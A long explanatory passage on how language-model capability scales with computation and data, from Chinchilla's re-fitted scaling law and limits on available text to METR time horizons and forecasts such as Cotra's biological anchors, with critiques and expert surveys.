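Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The team's files gave $\beta$ as 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 added to the error by inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The old constants implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted the figure of about 20 from Hoffmann's other two methods. The re-fit also gives about 20.

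DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the re-fitted constants, its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion weights but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97. The two predictions differ by little more than 1%, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. The formula predicts error in guessing text, and a small change in that error can accompany a large change in what a model gets right.

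### What each improvement costs

The data term halves for every twelvefold increase in data if $\beta$ is 0.28, and for every 6.5-fold increase if $\beta$ is 0.37. Frank's small models, which needed about nine times as much text, fall in between. Cutting Chinchilla's data term to an eighth would require training Chinchilla on roughly 400 trillion tokens at the higher exponent, or over two quadrillion at the lower one.

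The computation needed grows even faster, because training takes about six FLOP per weight per token. Under the re-fit, halving both terms takes about 7.3 times as many weights and 6.7 times as much data, and therefore 49 times as much computation. Halving them again takes another 49 times, or 2,400 times the starting amount, and removes only half as much error as the first halving did. In this formula, adding weights and data always reduces error, but each further gain takes far more computation than the last.

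The formula has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports using it to balance model size and training data. Extrapolating from it is riskier. *Skaling* (2026) tests such formulas by fitting them to some training runs and using them to predict others. On one collection of runs, the formula's error was three to four times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. A newer formula did slightly better or much better, depending on which runs were used to fit it.

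A ratio of 20 tokens to each weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model costs less to run. Developers therefore often train small models on far more text than that ratio would give, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The largest model in Alibaba's first Qwen3 release, in April 2025, has 235 billion weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 150 per weight.

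### How much text is left

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised with figures for 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much public text people have written. They put the part of the web that search engines index at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of it is junk, and they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% without noticeably harming a model. They also judged that training on the usable part several times could make it worth up to five times as much. With both adjustments, the total is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens.

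The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens when they revised the paper, and had been growing about 2.4 times a year. On that trend, developers would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Qwen3 has not changed the picture much. Growing at 2.4 times a year from its 36 trillion tokens in 2025, a training set would reach 400 trillion in early 2028. (Alibaba had earlier models write some of those tokens, so its use of human text was lower.)

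There is plenty of text beyond the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and that the whole web, including pages search engines can't reach, holds about 3,100 trillion. But much of this is private, and a model trained on people's messages could reproduce them for strangers. Villalobos and colleagues also estimate that public video is equivalent to about another 1,350 trillion tokens, and images to about 300 trillion. No one knows how much a language model would gain from a trillion tokens of video.

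More text isn't always better. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment in which models did best when the researchers discarded about 90% of the raw web text. Counting tokens is a serious simplification here because it treats all observation as equal.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues measured what repetition is worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). If a model reads $U$ tokens once and then repeats them $R$ times, their formula treats this as equivalent to reading

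$$D' = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

new tokens, where $R^{*}$ is about 15.4. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, so the early repeats are nearly as good as fresh material. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

That ceiling depends on how one trains. Min's estimate that a large model could usefully go through its text 214 times assumed unusually small batches. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. That is about what a person hears and reads by adulthood, on the estimate quoted earlier. Repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually made predictions worse. Kim and colleagues got better results by penalising large weights about 30 times as strongly as usual and averaging the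 predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that with unlimited computation this method would need about a fifth as much data as the standard one to reach the same loss.

Extra computation lowered the $r$ defined earlier by a factor of only about five. Qwen3's training set is 180,000 times as large as a person's, so extra computation alone would close very little of that gap.

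### Text that models write

In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on the output of the one before. Rare facts and phrasings disappeared first, and after several generations the models wrote nonsense. Because the experiment replaced the human text with synthetic text, it doesn't prove that synthetic data can't work, though people often cite it as proof. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that models did not collapse when each generation kept the human text and added synthetic text to it.

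Training on reworded text seems to help. In Moonshot's tests for its 2025 model Kimi K2, a model trained ten times on the same passages answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 28.9%. Kang and colleagues found in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) that, with large amounts of data, models trained on one part reworded text and two parts web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster. Training on rewordings alone gave no such benefit.

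Rewording uses computation to get more out of old observations, as a student does by rewriting notes, but it adds no new ones. Synthetic text can go beyond its sources where something checks it, as a proof checker did for the 100 million proofs that AlphaProof generated. Nobody has shown that synthetic text could replace human text in fields without such a check, which is where the 400 trillion tokens matter most.

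### How fast the inputs have grown

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The two training runs compared with a brain earlier suggest a slightly slower rate of about fourfold a year, since Grok 4 used 25 times as much computation as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later. At fivefold growth, and with enough data, the removable part of the loss would halve about every two and a half years.

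Better algorithms let developers get more from each FLOP, but estimates of the gain vary widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency grew about threefold a year, with an interval of about twofold to fivefold.

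At the other extreme, Aaron Scher argued for a figure as high as 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He looked at the yearly fall in the training computation needed to match an earlier model's test scores. This approach counts improvements that Ho and colleagues' figure leaves out, such as reinforcement learning after pretraining. It also counts some gains that are hardly algorithmic. A small new model may match a large old one partly because it trained on text written by a still larger model, and the total leaves out the computation spent on that larger model.

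Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. On these figures, it has grown by a factor of between 15 and 300 a year. Raw computation would account for about 59% of the doublings at the low estimate and 28% at the high one.

It may not be possible to separate the gains from better algorithms from the gains from more computation. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested important inventions from 2012 to 2023 on small models and could account for only a small fraction of the gain Ho and colleagues had estimated. Most of the rest came from the change from older recurrent networks to the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with computation, so it helped small models far less than large ones. If that is right, much of the transformer's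 benefit existed only because developers were also spending more on training.

### Epoch's index of test scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number, which lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same test. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score 15% higher does not mean a model is 15% more capable.

The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. It reached 162 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth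 in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024.

The tests behind the index lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up elsewhere.

### METR's task horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by how long tasks take people. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve for how each model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

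GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, about 12 hours. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which would be 17-fold growth a year, though it later found an error that had raised recent values by up to 20%. Several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year. These rates all exceed the fivefold annual growth in training computation.

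Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" in spring 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the test has too few hard tasks. In January, METR had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but a month later METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

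Suppose 31 tasks each take a person 16 hours, and a model's odds of success halve whenever tasks become twice as long. If the model completes 24 of them, its odds are 24 to 7 and its horizon is about 55 hours. Completing three more raises its odds to 27 to 4 and roughly doubles its horizon, to 108 hours. The real uncertainty is similarly large. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. *How to game the METR plot* adds that developers deliberately train on the kinds of task METR uses, such as security puzzles and machine-learning exercises. This makes the horizon a poor guide to other work, even if developers aren't trying to game the plot.

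Another problem is that multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for an AI as tasks that take half an hour, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early exponential growth came from models moving through this range, where difficulty barely rises. For longer tasks, multiplying the length by the same factor adds nearly the same difficulty each time, so this effect can't explain the growth since.

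*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update to its tests. The new set has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

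### FrontierMath

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take a specialist weeks. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

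The two scores come from slightly different tests. The first version had 50 problems, and Epoch AI replaced it in June 2026 with a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the test may have caused some of the early failures, but they can't explain a rise from solving 5% of the problems to solving nearly all of them. At fivefold growth a year, training computation would have increased about 6.5 times in those 14 months. By the scaling law, halving the removable error takes much more than that, so most of the improvement must have come from something besides bigger pretraining runs.

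### What produced the gains

Epoch AI's table of scores contains some informal experiments, because developers sometimes release models that differ mostly in one respect.

| Main difference | Models | Index | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion to 70 billion weights | Llama 3.1-8B and 70B | 115.4 to 125.5 | 10.1 |
| 70 billion to 405 billion weights | Llama 3.1-70B and 405B | 125.5 to 129.0 | 3.5 |
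| 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens | Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B | 113.6 to 122.6 | 9.0 |
| Reinforcement learning and long reasoning | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 to 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Long reasoning, same basic model | Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking (July 2025) | 139.0 to 144.8 | 5.7 |

Within the Llama 3.1 family, 51 times as much computation appears to have added 13.6 points, or about 8 points per tenfold increase. The step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 implies about 10 points per tenfold increase. These estimates are rough, because a single score can be off by several points and Meta also improved the quality of its training text between Llama 2 and Llama 3. At either rate, fivefold annual growth in training computation would add 6 or 7 points a year, about half of the 14 points that the best models have gained.

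This calculation probably overstates the contribution of raw computation, because it assumes that the best model each year used five times as much as the last, and some used less. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher.

DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case. DeepSeek later said that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $300,000, compared with nearly $6 million to train V3, the model it started from. For about 5% more spending on training, R1 gained 6.6 points, which would take roughly a sevenfold increase in computation at the Llama 3.1 rate. However, part of the cost has moved from training to use, because R1 writes thousands of tokens of working before answering each hard question.

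A cleverer method beat a larger amount of text in GPT-5 and R1, which is evidence against the idea that models improve mainly by reading more of what people have written. I don't think it is evidence against accumulation in general, or at least not against accumulating computation. A model that practises on a million problems through reinforcement learning accumulates experience of its own, and a long chain of reasoning is extra computation on one question.

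Developers may also have made a one-time gain by scaling up reinforcement learning. If it takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, a developer can increase it a hundredfold while only roughly doubling the total. After that, it can grow only as fast as total computation. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast trend of recent years would slow in 2026 or 2027.

Progress at Anthropic hadn't slowed by October 2026. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the results. Since October 2025, the company's models had gained on its version of Epoch's index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains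 that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work.

That would make better methods, found faster with AI's help, the main reason progress sped up, though that AI still depends on computation. The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic removed from the public version most of what METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speedup look larger. The acceleration is clearest in models that the public can't use. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the released models alone could fit a single jump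 at Mythos with no change in the trend before or after it.

Running costs have also fallen. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company doesn't disclose how much computation it used to train either model.

### Test scores and practical work

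Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's measured progress had only doubled. METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence, with good reason. In an experiment it ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's models are much better, but people may not have become better at judging how much time they save. Even a correct figure for one person may not apply to the whole company, because a programmer who finishes in an hour may still wait a week for an experiment to run.

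Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. In that research, models complete far shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that include only tasks a computer can mark, which leaves out work with vague goals or with a history that only colleagues know.

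His data have their own selection problem. Researchers tend to give a better model harder and messier jobs, so its success rate can stay flat while it becomes more useful. Four months is also a short time over which to measure a trend. Still, a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean that a company can hand a model any job that takes a person 12 hours. The extra training has helped most on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The scaling law predicts only how well a model guesses the next token, not how much the training will help on other tasks.

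## Forecasts built on the comparison, and how they fared

Forecasters can also use the comparison between brains and machines to predict when machines will match people. They estimate how much a brain can store or compute, then work out when engineers will be able to build a machine with the same capacity.

### Turing's billion bits

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions.

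At the time, estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Turing leaned towards the low end and thought most of this held visual memories, which the imitation game doesn't need. He also thought computers were probably fast enough already, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining problem was programming. For his plan to educate a child machine, he assumed as a first approximation that the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a child, which makes $r$ about one.

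A billion bits is 125 megabytes, about the working memory of a home computer in 2000, so the storage was available when Turing predicted. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with five-minute conversations, and interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, playing a character, for the human 73% of the time. Turing's forecast required only 30%, so the program met his standard, about 25 years late. That standard is low, since ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, fooled interrogators 23% of the time in the same experiment.

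Meta's Llama 3.1-405B also met the standard. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure, although a smaller program might also have met the standard. Turing was further off on speed. The model needs about two FLOP per weight to write one token, or 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. At 1,000 operations a second, roughly the speed of the computers Turing knew, that would take 25 years.

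### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million, reached 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, ten times as much per dollar as Moravec had predicted. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could do 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second. Neither machine could think like a person, because a computer as fast as a brain still has to learn what the brain has learned. The graphics card would need about 60,000 years to do the computation used to train GPT-4.

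The inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed the brain was faster, at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, and predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that $1,000 would buy that speed by 2019. Reaching it takes about ten H100s, which went on sale in 2022 and cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Kurzweil also expected a machine to pass Turing's test by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that one would. Their rules require two-hour interviews, so Jones and Bergen's result doesn't settle the bet, but Kurzweil could still win it. A machine may therefore pass the test before $1,000 buys the speed he predicted, whereas the hardware Moravec predicted arrived early without the intelligence.

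### How Biological Anchors produces a date

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to include the training that the earlier forecasts left out. She was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. "TAI" is transformative AI, which would raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Her method has four steps:

1. Choose an anchor, a natural process whose computation one can estimate.
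2. Adjust it for how much less efficient machines are than nature.
3. Project how much computation developers will be able to afford each year, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.
4. Read off the date when the affordable amount passes the required amount.

The simplest anchor is the computation a brain does in one human lifetime. Cotra counted the first 32 years (a billion seconds), which gives the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP worked out earlier. She multiplied this by about 1,000 to get 10<sup>27</sup>, partly because existing models already needed far more data than a person does, and partly because people use far more energy to make things than nature uses to make their counterparts. She then reasoned that if the amounts of computation companies had already used were enough, somebody would have built transformative AI by 2020. Excluding those amounts raised the median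 to 10<sup>28</sup>.

Three other anchors start from a neural network that does ten times as much computation per second as a brain. For these she used the formula

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the training computation, $F$ is the FLOP the model performs per second of experience, and $H$ is the horizon, meaning how many seconds of experience go into one training example. The rest of the formula gives the number of examples, which grows with the number of weights, $P$. Cotra put $\alpha$ at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many weights needs about six times as many examples.

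Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, the amount of experience a model needs for each training example. A model that predicts the next word can be scored at once, so its horizon is about a second. One that has to learn how to master a new profession might need months or years. Cotra thought anything from a second to several years was plausible, and divided the range into three parts.

| Anchor | Median training computation, FLOP | Experience, in 32-year lifetimes | Weight |
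|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime of a brain | 10<sup>28</sup> | Not specified | 5% |
| Network, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> | 1 million | 20% |
| Network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 300 million | 10% |
| Network, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 3 billion | 30% |
| Network, horizon of about a year | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10 trillion | 15% |
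| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | Not specified | 10% |
| More than any of these | No estimate | Not specified | 10% |

The lifetimes are the computation divided by 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second and then by a billion seconds. They show how much each anchor depends on a guess about $r$. To become transformative, a machine needs a million lifetimes of experience with the shortest horizon and ten trillion with the longest, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

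Real training mixes short and long tasks, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In Cotra's example, a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

To get from the table to a date, suppose that developers can afford 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP in some year. That covers the three anchors that need the least computation, which have 35% of the weight, and about half of the fourth, which adds 15%. The chance that transformative AI is affordable that year is then about 50%. Cotra projected that developers would reach this point around the middle of the century. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a blogger's review of the forecast, gives her estimates as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost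 80% by 2100. Other assumptions gave very different results. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her estimate for 2036 was 18%, but it fell to 2% with her conservative inputs and rose to 45% with her aggressive ones. When she released the draft, Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her estimates were still very much in flux.

### What happened when training passed a lifetime

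Training runs had passed the raw lifetime figure of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by April 2022, when Google announced its language model PaLM. PaLM had 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which at six FLOP per weight per token comes to 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Grok 4 later used 500 times the lifetime figure.

Cotra's totals assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison has to adjust for the better algorithms that later models use. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, Grok 4's training in 2025 was equivalent to about 240 times its raw total, or 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, which is ten times the adjusted lifetime anchor.

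Training models with more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime (the "lifetime anchor") brought chatbots, coding agents and new mathematics. Cotra foresaw some of this in July 2020, when she described how a company might automate customer service by training a model on web text, fine-tuning it on transcripts of calls, and improving it with people's ratings. Developers soon built chatbots in much the same way. But economic growth has not increased tenfold, so a machine can far exceed the anchor and still not be transformative. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra had given a weight of only 5%, and against assuming that equal computation brings equal ability.

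### The error in algorithmic progress

According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), most forecasts by early 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Alexander asked why Cotra's premises had held up so well when the date she forecast looked about twenty years too late.

His answer draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a related model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the model's inputs with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, because each year raw computation alone grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient.

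The forecasts of hardware and spending were good. Cotra assumed that a training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion at 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, for a total of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson assumed that efficiency would grow about 30% a year, but the measured gain was 200%. Over five years, a 30% annual gain multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and a 200% gain multiplies it by 243.

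Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of programs that recognise images, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly improve their methods for a task that no machine can yet do. Alexander points to later research showing that the measured rate depends heavily on the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so it left little room for better methods, while the hardest tasks still left plenty.

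With Crox's numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. A cruder calculation gives similar dates. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it reaches Cotra's 32-second anchor in 2027, the nine-hour anchor in late 2030 and the one-year anchor in 2034. These dates are close together because a thousandfold increase takes about three years at that rate. The calculation assumes that money, electricity and useful data grow fast enough, and that better algorithms help as much with hard tasks as with predicting text.

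Alexander notes that 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because they have seen the same rapid progress that went into the corrected inputs. Nobody can check the date yet, since transformative AI has not arrived. The anchors could be wrong even if the inputs are right, and only the anchor with the lowest compute estimate has been tested.

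Alexander thinks the 32-second anchor has also failed, because models can now do tasks that take people hours. But those tasks are what METR's horizon describes, whereas Cotra's describes the examples a model learns from. A model trained mostly on short examples might learn to do long tasks, as Cotra suggested. By the calculation above, effective compute has not yet reached that anchor's median, so it is too early to rule it out.

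### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research, objected in 2021 that the anchors had no real connection to how developers would build AI. He also expected new methods to make such calculations obsolete, because if existing methods would need until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones sooner. In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky placed the right amount of training somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from experience. New methods would move machines towards childhood, so in the terms used here, he expected $r$ to fall.

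Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism attacked assumptions the report explicitly did not make. He distinguished the report's estimate of when enough computation would be affordable from a complete forecast of when AI would arrive.

Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date but that no new paradigm has appeared. A critic of Alexander's review counters that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Their effect was large, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Whether they count as a new paradigm partly depends on definitions, because a forecaster can convert any improvement into effective compute once it has happened, though this doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

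The same critic doubts that averaging the anchors achieves anything. When someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of about five. That works for counting car dealerships, but not when a single guess could be off by a factor of a trillion, and averaging that guess with other unsupported ones doesn't help. The critic's example is the evolution anchor, which is based largely on the nervous systems of tiny worms.

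Alexander had already argued in his review that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change Cotra's date. The worms therefore did little harm to the median, but the remaining anchor may still be wrong. The critic has the stronger argument here, because no one has tested whether a network needs three billion lifetimes of experience.

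The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford even as much computation as the evolution anchor requires. Alexander replied that the model was still useful because it turned the assumption into a date. Nostalgebraist also noted that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image recognition, and that forecast turned out to be the input that mattered most. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges.

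Yudkowsky has since argued that the error did practical damage. His *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* says that a median timeline of about thirty years controlled Open Philanthropy's funding and kept people with shorter timelines from being heard. One respondent agrees that this was roughly the foundation's view in 2020, but says it made little difference to grants for technical research, because people already preferred to plan for AI arriving early, when their work would matter most.

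That reply attributes the late date mainly to Cotra's omission of AI that speeds up AI research. Crox's figures suggest otherwise for the years up to 2025, when algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed even though AI was doing little of the research. The omission may matter more from now on. METR estimates that AI has caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025.

### What experts expect

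In late 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the two answers should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and that the wording of the question strongly affected their answers.

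In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 was closer to 40%.

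Both surveys may be too cautious. The institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to expect the date to move earlier, but how much earlier is unclear because models have improved faster on benchmarks than in practical work.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, puts more weight on those trends. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Alexander reports that the group expects AI to start seriously improving itself once it can do tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours in spring 2026 to two working weeks in early 2027 and three working months around the start of 2028. These dates are only extrapolations, and Alexander warns that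 the horizon needed in real work may correspond to a very different number on METR's chart. Self-improvement is an earlier milestone than either survey asked about, so the dates don't directly contradict 2050.

### What surveys can show about the argument

Survey questions are mostly about when machines will surpass people, and hardly ever about why. One researcher may expect it because machines will accumulate more experience and computation, and another because somebody will discover a better way to learn. If both answer 2040, the results won't show that their reasons differ. Even if the date proved correct, that wouldn't show that accumulation was the cause.

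Some questions in a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 matched the inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her forecasts with the tournament's on the price of computation, spending on it and algorithmic efficiency. Superforecasters had excellent records in other fields, but their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, compared with Cotra's $1 billion by 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million, so the superforecasters had badly underestimated how much computation companies would buy.

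Such questions test whether machines will accumulate as much experience and computation as the argument assumes. To learn what experts think this will achieve, a survey would need conditional questions, such as how much later they would expect AGI if training computation stopped growing in 2027.
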